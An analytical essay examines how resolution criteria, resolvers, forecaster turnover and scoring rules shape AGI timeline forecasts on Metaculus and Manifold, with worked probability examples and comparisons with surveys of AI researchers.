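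Even with a new baseline, somebody may have to decide what "learn from experience" means. One trader observed that a strict resolver might require a model to keep retraining itself, while a lenient one might accept extensive note-taking. Three AI agents that trade on Manifold are a possible test case. In 2026 they commented on the site's question *Will we get AGI before 2027?* that they lose their working memory whenever it fills up and have to reconstruct it from notes, which they offered as evidence that they were not AGI. Another commenter linked to a *Nature* article that argued AI had already reached human-level intelligence.

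The change of resolver may have affected prices. The 2027 market fell from 19% in April 2025 to 3% on 9 May 2026. One trader, asked about an earlier fall, suggested that people had realised the creator was gone and that moderators would be "predictably more conservative". Another attributed it to fading excitement about new models. Part of the decline since April 2025 must also be due to a year passing without AGI, so one cannot tell from the prices how much was due to the moderators.

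Traders in a Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 were unsure how its creator would resolve it. The creator promised to resolve it Yes if they believed that a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. One trader objected that asking industry experts was like asking car salesmen how good their cars were. Another asked what would happen if experts called a system weak AGI even though it couldn't finish *Montezuma's Revenge*. The creator expected weak AGI to arrive in time but bet on No because they doubted that the experts would recognise it.

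Some creators handle unexpected events well. One prediction in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* concerned a stock market listing by the AI company xAI, which then merged with SpaceX. When a trader asked whether a SpaceX listing would count, the creator said yes, so people could adjust their bets before the listing. Another prediction there concerns AI that remembers skills for a long time "like a human". A trader could not see how anyone would know when AI had achieved this, and a quick answer from the creator would not solve that problem.

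A creator can also hand the decision to someone else. In Manifold's *An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*, the creator promised to follow the verdict of Forbes columnist Rob Toews, even if they disagreed with it. This let the creator trade in the market without a conflict of interest, but the result still depended on one person's judgement. The market resolved No on 15 December 2025.

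### Putting a number on the ruling

The creator who expected weak AGI but bet on No was treating the technology and the ruling as separate questions. A forecaster can combine them in the same way as for a company's announcement:

P(yes) = P(capability) × P(yes | capability) + P(no capability) × P(yes | no capability)

Here P(yes | capability) is the chance that the resolver enters Yes if a qualifying system exists, and P(yes | no capability) is the chance if none exists. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a qualifying system will exist by the deadline. They also think the resolver has a 70% chance of entering Yes if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The forecast should be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44, or 44%.

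The resolution risk in this example is the chance of either mistake, which is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, or 20%. This is more than the 16-point difference between the forecast and the chance of the capability, because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out in the forecast. They cancel out completely if the capability has a 50% chance and the resolver is wrong 20% of the time in either direction. The forecast is then also 50%, even though the resolution risk is still 20%.

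Readers usually have to work backwards from the forecast to the chance of the capability. Under the first set of assumptions, a forecast of 44% implies a (0.44 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05) = 60% chance of the capability. If the resolver would recognise a qualifying system 90% of the time, the same forecast implies only 46%. If cautious moderators replaced the original resolver and cut the chance of recognition from 70% to 50%, the forecast would drop from 44% to 32%.

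The number of judges and the voting rule also affect the chance of a Yes. Suppose each judge has an independent 70% chance of accepting a borderline system. A majority of three, as on the strong AGI question's committee, would accept it 78% of the time. Three Manifold moderators, who have to be unanimous, would agree on Yes only 34% of the time and on No 3% of the time, so the market would resolve N/A the remaining 63% of the time. The Mathematical Olympiad market on Manifold needed only one of two people, Yudkowsky or the AI researcher Paul Christiano, to agree, which would make the chance of a Yes 91%. Real judges read the same reports and talk to each other, which would make these differences smaller.

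### The spirit and the letter

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* compares voiding an ambiguous question with letting an arbiter decide it. Voiding the question wastes the forecasters' work. An arbiter can preserve that work, but if the decision is hard to predict, the scores depend partly on how well forecasters guessed the arbiter's views. Long-term questions are especially likely to become ambiguous because the world has more time to change in ways the writer didn't expect.

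Metaculus prefers to follow the written text wherever it reasonably can, mainly for fairness. If two people read the criteria carefully and interpret them differently, one of them is likely to get a bad score without having made a mistake. Following the text reduces that risk because forecasters can predict most rulings from it. For example, they can tell that a 15-minute Turing test won't satisfy Barnett's question, whatever the administrators think of the model.

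A predictable answer can still be silly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says that Metaculus questions fairly often resolve against the common-sense answer because of a technicality. The commenter considers the average Manifold market far too vague, but worries that requiring Metaculus's precision would discourage many people from asking questions.

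Discretion works best when people agree on what a question was meant to ask and only the wording is faulty. Probably nobody who bet on an xAI listing cared which company's name was on the shares. The ownerless AGI markets were harder because traders disagreed about what counts as AGI. Some thought a demanding Turing test was a necessary part of it, and others thought the test was useless. They had no shared intention for the moderators to preserve, so any ruling would have changed the bet for some of them.

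This favours a literal reading of the abilities that an AGI question requires, with discretion for side issues such as a defunct contest or a renamed company. But neither Metaculus AGI question can be read purely literally, because the administrators must interpret phrases such as "well-designed", "satisfactorily" and "sufficiently similar". Forecasters therefore have to guess how strict the administrators will be.

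Administrators could reduce the guesswork by ruling now on likely cases, such as whether a robot that builds only the Ferrari's engine would qualify, or whether a language model connected to a separate robot controller is one system. Metaculus is cautious about such clarifications because they can hurt people who forecast under a different interpretation, and the strong question has been open for more than six years. But forecasters can still revise their dates after an early clarification. If the administrators wait until a laboratory claims to have met the criteria, the ruling may settle the question before anyone who read the criteria differently can change their forecast.

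## What differences between related questions show

Related AGI questions usually differ not only in their wording but also in who answered them, how recently they did so and which statistic the platform displays. The gap between their forecast dates is good evidence about the effect of the wording only if it is larger than these other differences could produce.

### Which question can come first

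Suppose question A requires everything that question B requires, plus something else. Any event that settles A then settles B as well, so for every date *t*

P(A by *t*) ≤ P(B by *t*)

A's median and quartiles must therefore fall on the same dates as B's or later, but logic doesn't limit how much later. If B requires passing a Turing test and A also requires a model car task, A's median could be a week after B's or fifty years after it.

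Few AGI questions are nested so neatly. The strong question doesn't include the Atari game, so it could resolve before the weak one without contradiction. The strong question and Barnett's long adversarial Turing test are closer to being nested, because both involve two hours of hostile questioning. In October 2025, the median was May 2029 for the long test and June 2033 for the strong question, which is the expected order. That order isn't guaranteed, though, because the strong question accepts non-expert judges and also accepts a credible statement from a developer.

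Comparing medians can also produce contradictions that aren't real. In Metaculus figures that probably date from July 2026, the median date for weak AGI was 3 September 2027, and the median wait from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Adding the two gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the strong question's median for the first *general* AI. But medians can't be added this way when the waits have long tails, and forecasters gave a 25% chance that the wait from weak AGI to superintelligence would exceed 117 months. If we fit skewed curves to the published quartiles and treat the two waits as independent, the median for superintelligence is around 2032, after the strong question's median.

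The forecasts on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet are harder to reconcile with those on the long test. On 30 October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's question about the bet gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning before 2030. The long test's median was still 10 May 2029, with an upper quartile in October 2033. Linear interpolation between those two dates gives only about a 54% chance that the long test will be passed before 2030.

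If every win for Kurzweil also counted as a pass under Barnett's rules for the long test, the second probability would be at least as high as the first. It is lower, so at least 31 of the 85 percentage points must come from cases in which Kurzweil wins but nobody publishes a qualifying long test by the end of 2029. This could happen if the bet's committee chose judges who weren't AI experts, or if the result came out in January 2030. Such cases would have to make up more than a third of Kurzweil's wins, which seems like a lot.

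On these figures alone, one might conclude that the requirement for expert judges lowers the forecast by about 30 points.

### The same bet on two platforms

Manifold also has markets on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. The bet has the same terms on both platforms, so it can serve as a control for checking that conclusion.

| Date | Question | Chance of a pass by the end of 2029 | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
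| April 2025 | Manifold, main market | 58% | Not shown |
| July 2025 | Manifold, duplicate market | 60% | 63 |
| 19 September 2025 | Metaculus | 85% | 524 |
| 30 October 2025 | Metaculus | 85% | 525 |
| November 2025 | Manifold, main market | 52% | Not shown |
| November 2025 | Manifold, market with Metaculus' title | 55% | Not shown |
| June 2026 | Manifold, main market | 54% | 985 |

The two November prices come from the list of related markets on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, and the June 2026 price from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. In autumn 2025 the platforms' forecasts for the same bet differed by 30 to 33 points. That difference is as large as the one on Metaculus between the bet and the long test, so the expert judges may explain little or none of the Metaculus gap.

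Manifold's price for the bet was also close to the 54% that Metaculus' forecasters implied for the long test. The 85% is the outlier, and a likelier explanation is who made those forecasts or how old they are. The 85% could still be right, since the bet is still open and Manifold's traders could be mistaken.

Manifold's main market and its market with Metaculus' title were only three points apart in November, so two questions on the same terms can agree closely when they share a platform. Traders can buy in the market with the lower price and sell in the other until the prices meet. They can't close a gap between Manifold and Metaculus this way, because nobody can buy or sell forecasts on Metaculus.

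A Manifold trader who believed the Metaculus forecast could have bought "Yes" at 54% in June 2026. If the true chance was 85%, the expected return was about 14% a year in play money until the end of 2029. Traders who expected to earn more on questions that resolved within weeks may have passed this up, so a long-term price can stay wrong even when some traders know it is wrong.

Another Manifold market shows how loosely such prices can fit together. In November 2025 its traders gave a 56% chance that the main market on the bet would go above 80% before the end of 2026. A fair price should equal the average of the prices that traders expect later. If the price had a 56% chance of reaching 80%, it would have to average about 16% in the remaining cases to justify the 52% at which it then stood:

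0.56 × 80% + 0.44 × 16% ≈ 52%

Traders would therefore have had to expect news within about a year that nearly settled the bet either way. That was a strange expectation for a test scheduled for 2029, and by June the price had moved only two points.

### Who answered, and how long ago

Metaculus and Manifold attract different people, but the forecasters can also differ between two questions on the same platform. Three times as many people had forecast on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet as on the long test, and Metaculus doesn't show how many forecast on both. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which makes the effective groups much smaller. If all the forecasts still stood, the newest 17 of the 175 on the long test would carry about half the weight, as would the newest 30 of the 525 on the bet. A few dozen people with different views could account for much of the gap.

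The 85% may also be out of date. Only one forecaster joined the question between Barnett's copy of 19 September and the copy of 30 October, and the probability did not change. When "AGI When?" opened on Manifold, its description quoted Metaculus forecasts of about 88% for the bet and July 2028 for the long test. By October 2025 the long test's median had moved ten months later, while the probability for the bet had fallen only three percentage points. Forecasters on the bet may have had good reasons to change their forecasts so little, but the probability would also have barely moved if most of them had stopped checking the question.

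A clearer case is a small Metaculus question on when an AI will pass a "laugh test". In the copy from 17 October 2025, the median was 22 January 2026 and the lower quartile was 20 December 2024. At least a quarter of the probability was therefore on dates that had already gone by, although the question was still open. The chance that an AI had passed the test without anyone reporting it could justify putting some probability on past dates, but probably not that much.

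The effect on the median can be large. A straight line between the lower quartile and the median puts about 44% of the probability before 17 October 2025. After that share is removed, the new median is halfway through the remaining 56%, where the old curve reaches 72%, in about March 2028. This moves the median more than two years later without any change in opinion about AI. A reader who compares the uncorrected date with one from a busier question could easily attribute those two years to the wording.

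Forecasts on questions with few forecasters can also be inconsistent with forecasts on the busier questions they depend on. In the same copy, 41 people gave a median of 1.33 years between a pass on the "silver" Turing test and the development of AGI. The weak AGI question requires a test of that kind and three other tasks, so the silver test should be passed no later than weak AGI arrives. The wait from the silver test to strong AGI should therefore be at least as long as the wait from weak to strong AGI, and the weak and strong medians were then 5.7 years apart. The silver question may define AGI differently, and a difference between medians isn't the same as a median wait, but the gap of more than four years between the two figures is more likely to come from the 41 forecasters than from the wording.

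### One market, many headline years

The expected year on Manifold's "AGI When?" changed substantially while the question's criteria stayed the same. A copy of the page saved in December 2025 shows 2032, and one saved on 9 May 2026 shows 2046. It appears that traders moved their forecast back by 14 years in five months.

The copies' save dates are misleading. In the Manifold copy showing 2032, traders discuss OpenAI's o1 model as new and ask what to do if GPT-5 disappoints, so that copy is probably from late 2024. The Manifold copy showing 2046 lacks comments that appear in copies from 7 March 2026, so it is probably older than those. The amount traded is another check on the order of the copies.

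| Expected year | Play money traded | Probable date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 650,000 | Late 2024 |
| 2031 | 970,000 | April 2025 |
| 2034 | 980,000 | May 2025 |
| 2046 | 1.1 million | Between May 2025 and February 2026 |
| 2036 and 2038 | 1.1 million | March 2026 |

In this order, the headline date rose to 2046 and then fell by at least eight years. It had been volatile before. Manifold's copy from April 2025 includes a two-month-old comment in which a user asks why the figure had just moved from 2027 to 2029.

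The year 2046 was also inconsistent with the probability Manifold traders gave the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. On a scale that ends in 2049, every outcome up to the end of 2029 is at least 20 years earlier than the last option. An average of 2046 is only three years earlier than that option, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 could be at most 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. A system that won the bet should nearly always satisfy "AGI When?" too, yet traders gave the bet between 52% and 60% in every copy from 2025 and 2026.

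By the same calculation, the two March figures allow at most 65% (for 2036) and 55% (for 2038), which just about fits the bet's price. The 2046 figure therefore looks more like a temporary distortion than a settled opinion. A comment in the oldest copy from Manifold suggests how such a distortion could arise. One trader could move the average a lot if nobody else was ready to trade against them, and the option for 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044. As the commenter was writing, 2043 jumped to 13%. An increase from 3% to 13%, taken evenly from the other years, would raise an average of 2031 by more than a year.

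Both March copies are from Manifold and have the same comments and save date, but one displays 2036 and the other 2038. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2049 is enough to produce that difference, and it need not change the median.

Some of the later dates may still reflect how traders read the criteria. In the March copies, one trader reports selling because somebody would have to organise the test and build a "deeply misaligned" model willing to pass as human, which could delay the answer by years. The market is only about when a capable system exists, so this trader was arguably acting on a requirement that isn't in the text.

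The choice of statistic and the length of the scale can separate two forecasts even when the forecasters agree completely. Suppose a person gives 60% to 2030, 20% to 2040 and 20% to 2100:

| How the platform displays the forecast | Headline year |
|---|---|
| Median | 2030 |
| Average, if 2049 stands for all later years | 2036 |
| Average, if 2080 stands for all later years | 2042 |
| Average on an unlimited scale | 2046 |

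The end of the scale affects a median much less. In August 2025, Metaculus showed only 1.3% of the probability for the long test falling after 2100, the end of that question's scale.

Traders also have to know that Manifold's last option, 2049, covers all later years. One trader had bet heavily on dates after 2025 and then worried about losing everything if AGI arrived in 2051. Someone who thought the market covered only dates up to 2049 would leave out the 20% for 2100 in the example and get an average of 2032 or 2033 instead of 2036. LEAP's 2050 forecast involves a similar choice about late dates, because it is conditional on agreement before 2100.

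Matching forecast dates can be just as misleading. In early 2025 a Manifold trader noted that a large gap between Metaculus and Manifold had closed, with both forecasts now at 2030, though "with different definitions". The Metaculus figure was a median for a test that included a model car, and the Manifold figure was an average for a conversation test, so the two could match only by coincidence.

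### The survey of AI researchers

Randomly assigning people to different versions of a question removes many of these problems. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, did this in a survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey's forecast dates are old, but the comparison between versions is still useful.

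One version asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another asked when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the tasks milestone by 2047 and the occupations milestone by 2116, 69 years later. The analysis used 1,714 answers for tasks and 774 for occupations. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164, and the 2016 survey also had a gap of more than 60 years, so the gap wasn't an accident of one sample.

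The order of the two dates is as surprising as the size of the gap. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that do every task better can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The forecasts put occupations later, which violates the limit described at the start of this section. Each researcher's answer could be consistent with their other beliefs, but random groups of this size should not differ by decades in the wrong direction unless the questions themselves caused the difference.

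Differences other than the words "task" and "occupation" may have caused the 69-year gap. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on all occupations, respondents also had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further away. In the preprint of the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some people may have associated occupations with physical work, or answered about adoption despite the instruction. The experiment shows that the differences between the two versions together changed the dates, but not how much of the gap each one caused.

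The exact size of the gap depends on how the answers are combined. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the individual responses. When researchers had to say how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 for tasks and 70 for occupations, still a gap of 50 years. The mean answer for occupations was about 784,000 years, because the analysis recorded "never" as 100 million years. One such answer can outweigh hundreds of others, which is a good reason to avoid averaging years on an open scale.

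Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and pools the forecasts, which gives a median of 2073. The pooled date is easier to quote, but it isn't close to either of the original forecasts. The argument for pooling is that readers tend to pick one of the two anyway. Of seven papers that cited either result, six gave only the date for tasks and one also gave the much later date for occupations.

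The survey also tested whether the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance of the event within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about tasks, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34, although both groups had the same definition of the event.

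Platforms also use these forms. A yes-or-no question with a deadline resembles the second form, which produced later dates in the survey. But on Metaculus, the yes-or-no question on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet gave the more optimistic forecast, so this effect can't easily explain the 85%.

These results probably overstate how much wording affects forecasts on a platform. Survey respondents answered once, in about 15 minutes, and were not scored for accuracy. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Platform forecasters can read the full resolution criteria, compare related questions and correct themselves. Some may still skip the criteria, and the survey can't be used to estimate how many do.

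### A clean test

A platform could measure the effect of one clause by randomly dividing volunteers into three groups. Two groups would receive the current criteria of the strong AGI question, and the third would receive the same text without the model car requirement. The difference between the two identical groups would show how much the dates vary by chance. The third group's dates would have to differ from the others by clearly more than that to show that the clause had an effect.

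Everything else should be the same for each group. The groups would answer during the same two weeks, on the same scale, with an option for dates beyond its end. They would not see one another's forecasts or the existing community median. Each person's forecast would count equally, because weighting recent answers more heavily would make the result depend on who logged in last. The platform should publish the full distributions as well as the medians, since a clause might change only the late tail.

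Both versions should be real questions with the same resolver and scoring rule. Otherwise forecasters would have little reason to read the criteria closely. Since they might not be scored for a decade, the platform could also pay them to take part. AI Impacts offered its respondents $50, after a trial in which payment raised the response rate. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey team asked test respondents to think aloud while they answered. Doing the same here would show whether people had noticed the car requirement.

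The groups would need to be fairly large because people disagree so much. In Adamczewski's figures, the middle 70% of researchers gave answers between 7 and 50 years for a 50% chance of automating all tasks. With that much disagreement, a test would need roughly 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a clause that lengthened the expected wait by half. To detect an increase of a quarter, such as from four years to five, it would need about 280 per group. Half of the strong question's 1,900 forecasters would be more than enough.

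After collecting the first forecasts, the platform could show everyone the other version and ask for a second date. Comparing each person's two dates would show how much the car requirement changes their forecast, without differences between groups affecting the result. This round has to come second because people who see both versions know what the experiment is testing and may invent a gap that they would not have produced on their own. It would also expose contradictions, since nobody should give the version without the car requirement a later date than the version with it.

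The first round would be difficult to run on Manifold, because a market has one price and traders can move between related markets. Manifold would have to run closed markets with separate groups, each large enough that no one person could set the price. Metaculus would need to change much less, because it already collects each forecaster's probability curve and hides the combined forecast when a question opens.

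## Do forecasters respond to the wording or to the idea of AGI

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, so the evidence has to come from the reasons forecasters give, how the medians move after news, and how well the platform rewards careful work. This evidence is relevant to two hypotheses. The wording hypothesis is that forecasters estimate when a system will meet the written criteria. The mood hypothesis is that they estimate when AI will seem generally capable, and that the criteria hardly affect the date they enter.

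### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses differ most clearly when news concerns a listed task but not AI in general, or the reverse.

| News | Wording hypothesis | Mood hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A robot builds a complicated model kit | The strong median moves earlier and the weak one hardly changes | Both move, depending on the publicity |
| A general-purpose model explores all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* | The weak median moves earlier and the strong one hardly changes | Little change, because few people care about an old game |
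| AI proves a famous theorem | Little change | Both medians move earlier |
| Metaculus relaxes a condition | The median moves if that condition was an obstacle | No change |

In practice, the two hypotheses make overlapping predictions. Someone who has read every line of the strong question could still choose an earlier date after an AI produces a mathematical proof, because AI that does research mathematics may soon help to design better robots. Both hypotheses also predict a later median for the strong question than for the weak one, since the titles alone ("general" and "weakly general") suggest that order. The fact that the medians have always been in that order is therefore not evidence that anyone read the criteria.

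### What users say about one another

In a forum discussion from about 2024, when the medians were roughly 2027 and 2032, one participant called the dates highly unreasonable given the criteria. On the weak question, they argued, a judge could unmask any mainstream chatbot by asking for something its developers forbid, and hardly any leading model could meet the old limit on SAT exams in the training data. The participant suspected that forecasters were going by how much they "feel the AGI".

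Another participant thought it was unclear what people were forecasting, but pointed out that all the listed tasks are short. On this view, the median could be early because forecasters read the criteria and found them easy to meet.

The complaint also depends on Metaculus keeping the text and applying it strictly. Metaculus has since removed the SAT limit, and Jones and Bergen used a page of instructions to get a model to pose convincingly as a person. A forecaster who read both conditions in 2024 and expected neither to be an obstacle for long had a sound reason to choose an early date. The median does not show whether forecasters reasoned this way or read only the title.

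One forum participant, however, suspected that most Metaculus users habitually check how a question's criteria depart from its intent. The same participant thought that without the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement, the weak AGI question would be "far from AGI".

In a separate thread, a reader objected to a report that cited Metaculus for the claim that AI would be better than people at "all relevant tasks" in 2042. The reader expected forecasters to give quite a bit of weight to the exact criteria, which don't require this. The report's author replied that they had thought this was what AGI meant. The author had interpreted the forecast by the question's title, which is a different mistake from forecasting by the title.

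None of these participants had data on what other forecasters read. People who argue about resolution criteria on a forum probably care more about the exact wording than most of the strong question's 1,900 forecasters do.

### Reasons that forecasters wrote down

Better evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, in which teams had to summarise their arguments. The tournament's version of the strong AGI question replaced the model car condition with one about *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the summaries that Hadshar collected, teams considered the question's four conditions separately. One team expected a system to pass the exam and the programming test first. Another thought that language models might meet the Turing test condition within a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate.

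Forecasters had to give a date by which they were 95% sure the event would have happened. One team answered "never" for this date because it put the long-run chance of human extinction above 5%.

The same summaries also cite general opinion as evidence. One team's arguments for an early date included the fact that the weak question's median on Metaculus had moved six years closer that year. The team also suggested deferring somewhat to the Metaculus community because of the community's track record. A shift in general opinion on Metaculus could therefore influence even forecasters who had read their own question closely.

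The tournament's forecasters also answered questions with other definitions, and their answers were far apart:

| Definition | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system meets the four conditions | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output in some year is at least 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

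If these people had been forecasting one general idea of advanced AI, their forecasts in the different rows should have been much closer. The first row comes from the tournament, in which about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered the question. The others come from an unpaid survey afterwards, so part of the difference between the first row and the rest may be due to who answered. Who answered can't explain the difference between the second and third rows, because the same 78 superforecasters gave both answers.

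This is good evidence that skilled forecasters can distinguish a test from the idea behind it when they are given a short definition. It is weaker evidence about Metaculus, where users can enter a date without reading the detailed resolution criteria.

### How much the "key factors" show

Metaculus lets users attach "key factors" to a question and vote on how strongly each one affects the forecast. On 6 December 2026, Metaculus showed twelve for the strong question. They include a collapse in AI funding, US regulation, a war over Taiwan, export controls on chips, long-term contracts for computing power, and a decision by AI executives to stop racing one another. None concerns the Turing test, the model car or either exam. The two closest are whether AI agents can reliably complete chains of more than 50 steps and whether AI can apply knowledge in unfamiliar situations, and both would matter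 under almost any definition of AGI.

The list only weakly supports the mood hypothesis. A key factor is something that might change, and the model car is a fixed part of the question. A forecaster who thought only about the car could still name funding and chips, because both affect how soon a robot will build it. Suppose a list that omits all the tests has a 90% chance of appearing if the mood hypothesis is true and a 60% chance if the wording hypothesis is true. Someone who started out undecided should then give the mood hypothesis a probability of only 60%.

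The list is also weak evidence because most of its labels look reversed, possibly because of a display error. For example, it lists a funding collapse and a war over Taiwan as events that would "hasten" AGI, and reliable AI agents as a development that would delay it.

Very few people vote on the factors. On 30 October 2025, the five factors that Metaculus showed for the weak question had 50 votes between them, although about 1,700 people had made a forecast. The Taiwan war had 27 votes, and "AI become student of arts university in Vienna" had 22. The latter is apparently a joke about Adolf Hitler, whom Vienna's art academy rejected. The four factors other than this one also appear on the strong question's page, so somebody probably posted the same general list on both.

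Metaculus users have a small incentive to favour dramatic factors. Votes on a comment's key factors make up 20% of its score in a weekly contest, and a "high" impact vote counts for 5 points while a "low" one counts for 2. A major event such as a war will therefore score higher than a minor detail such as the use of 3 mm screws.

### What happened to the medians after news

Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing test made headlines in spring 2025. On 21 December 2024, before the result, the weak question's median on Metaculus was 11 December 2026, according to a copy from that day. By 18 July 2025, the median was 2 May 2027, almost five months later than before. Neither hypothesis predicts that good news about a listed test will move the forecast to a later date.

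We can't tell from these copies whether the news of those seven months moved the forecast earlier or later, because the passage of time could also have moved it. The December curve put a quarter of the probability before 10 September 2025, and by mid-July about a fifth of the total was probably on days that had passed without a resolution. The median would have moved to about January 2028 if every forecaster had removed that share and changed nothing else, and stayed at December 2026 if nobody had updated their forecast. The actual date lies between the two.

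A careful reader also had reason to ignore the result, since the Atari game remained.

Robot demonstrations should be more informative because they bear directly on only the strong question. But both medians moved earlier around the time of the chair-building robot demonstration in July. If the figures in the October 2026 copy date from July, the expected wait had fallen since the June copy by about 35% for the strong question and 44% for the weak one. News about robots can't explain why the wait fell proportionally more for the weak question, which doesn't involve a robot.

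The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are not relevant to any of the conditions that AI still had to meet, but they were a great surprise. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's models solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters that summer had still given only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

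The strong question's median moved almost seven months earlier between the copies from before and after these results. The direction fits the mood hypothesis, but the same period included the launch of GPT-6 Astra, its successes in video games and the simulated assembly robot in *AlphaNIST*. One of the key factors listed on the question's page is a November post arguing that an "intelligence explosion" will happen in 2027 after all. Any of these could have moved the date.

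The change was also modest for such a surprise. Between 22 December 2024 and 22 February 2025, when AI had achieved nothing comparable in mathematics, the strong median on Metaculus moved 21 months earlier, from 1 January 2032 to 4 April 2030. If excitement alone set the date, the proofs should have moved it more than the events of that winter did.

New participants may explain much of the winter's change. In early February 2025, Metaculus (2025) reported record numbers of new forecasters, mainly because of two contests. The strong question gained 62 forecasters between the two copies. They made up only 4% of its forecasters, but Metaculus weights recent forecasts so heavily that they would have carried more than half the total weight if nobody else had updated. The median could have moved by almost two years even if no existing forecaster had changed their mind.

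Forum users had suspected something similar in 2022, when the weak median dropped by six years to 2036. The number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 within a month. If the earlier forecasters had not updated their forecasts, the present formula would have given the 70 newcomers about seven-eighths of the weight. One user suggested that the newcomers might have been responding to new research papers, or panicking and following the crowd.

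Comparing both medians over the same periods removes some of these problems:

| Period between copies | Weak median | Strong median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to October 2025 | 10 months later | 17 months later |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 6 months later | 10 months earlier |
| March to June 2026 | 2 months later | 6 months later |
| June 2026 to the copy with July's figures | 10 months earlier | 27 months earlier |

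The medians moved in the same direction in three of the four periods, as the mood hypothesis predicts. This is weak evidence, because two coins tossed together four times would match at least three times in 31% of trials. The period in which the medians moved in opposite directions is harder to explain by mood alone, since a general change of opinion about AI should not delay one date while bringing the other closer.

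Edits to the criteria would be a better test of whether forecasters respond to the wording, because they change the wording without any news about AI. The removal of the SAT limit would be a good edit to test, but the surviving copies of the question date it only to within about three years, and the median forecast for weak AGI moved a long way in that time for other reasons. If Metaculus published the date of each edit, with the median just before it and a few weeks after, readers could see whether forecasters had responded.

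### What careful forecasting earns

Metaculus gives forecasters little reason to study a question that may stay open for decades. It averages each score over the period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, which is in 2199 for the strong question, and counts the days after an early resolution as zero.

If someone enters a perfect forecast on the strong question on 6 December 2026 and it resolves on 15 April 2030, the forecast will have stood for 1.9% of the question's scheduled life. On a date question, the "Baseline" score compares a forecast with an even spread over all dates, and the highest possible score is 183. After averaging, this forecaster gets 3.4. Metaculus gives 14 as the median score on questions of this type. A forecaster who says 80% throughout a yes-or-no question that runs to its scheduled close and resolves Yes gets 68, which is 20 times the score for the perfect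 forecast.

The reward for reading the criteria is even smaller. If reading them led a forecaster to double the probability placed around the correct date, the forecaster would gain about 35 points while the forecast stood, but less than one point after averaging.

Metaculus has a good reason for this rule. A question such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve early only as Yes. If the days after an early resolution didn't count, a forecaster could gain by starting close to 100% and lowering it towards the deadline. With the rule, an honest forecast based on the actual criteria still has the best expected score. But the rule makes the penalty for a lazy forecast on a very long question tiny, and the forecaster won't receive it for years.

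Copying the community prediction is easier than reading a question's resolution criteria. Metaculus acknowledges that a forecaster could get decent scores by doing so, which is why it hides the prediction at first. On the weak question, Metaculus took its one-off "spot" score on 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened. It normally takes this score when it reveals the community prediction, so almost everyone who has joined since could probably see the crowd's date before choosing their own.

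Old forecasts are a further problem. Time-averaged scores reward people who keep updating, and Metaculus acknowledges in its notes on the scoring system that someone with good judgement may do badly for lack of time. Users can now withdraw a forecast they no longer want to maintain. Metaculus also withdraws forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. That is about five weeks on a one-year question but almost 18 years on the strong question, so a forecast entered in December 2026 could stand unreviewed until late 2044.

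These incentives favour low effort, but a low-effort forecast may still be based on the wording rather than on mood. Someone may have read the strong question carefully in August 2020 and never returned, in which case their forecast would literally answer criteria that did not yet include the programming test. The Manifold trader who cited two of the criteria when betting against weak AGI by the end of 2025 had more to gain from reading them, since that market closed within the year.

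### A mixture of forecasters

Forecasters seem to respond to both the wording and the idea of AGI. Skilled forecasters in an organised tournament clearly distinguished between definitions. But shifts in the Metaculus medians are hard to trace to any task listed in the resolution criteria, and some of the largest could be due to changes in who was forecasting.

A median can't show how much of the weight belongs to forecasters who read the criteria and how much to those who go by mood. Suppose each group has half the weight, and the readers spread their probability evenly from 2028 to 2040 while the mood forecasters spread theirs evenly from 2027 to 2031. The readers' own median is 2034, but the combined median is early 2030, close to the strong question's current date. It is nearer to the mood forecasters' dates because their range is narrower. A crowd made up entirely of readers who expected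 rapid progress in robotics could have the same median.

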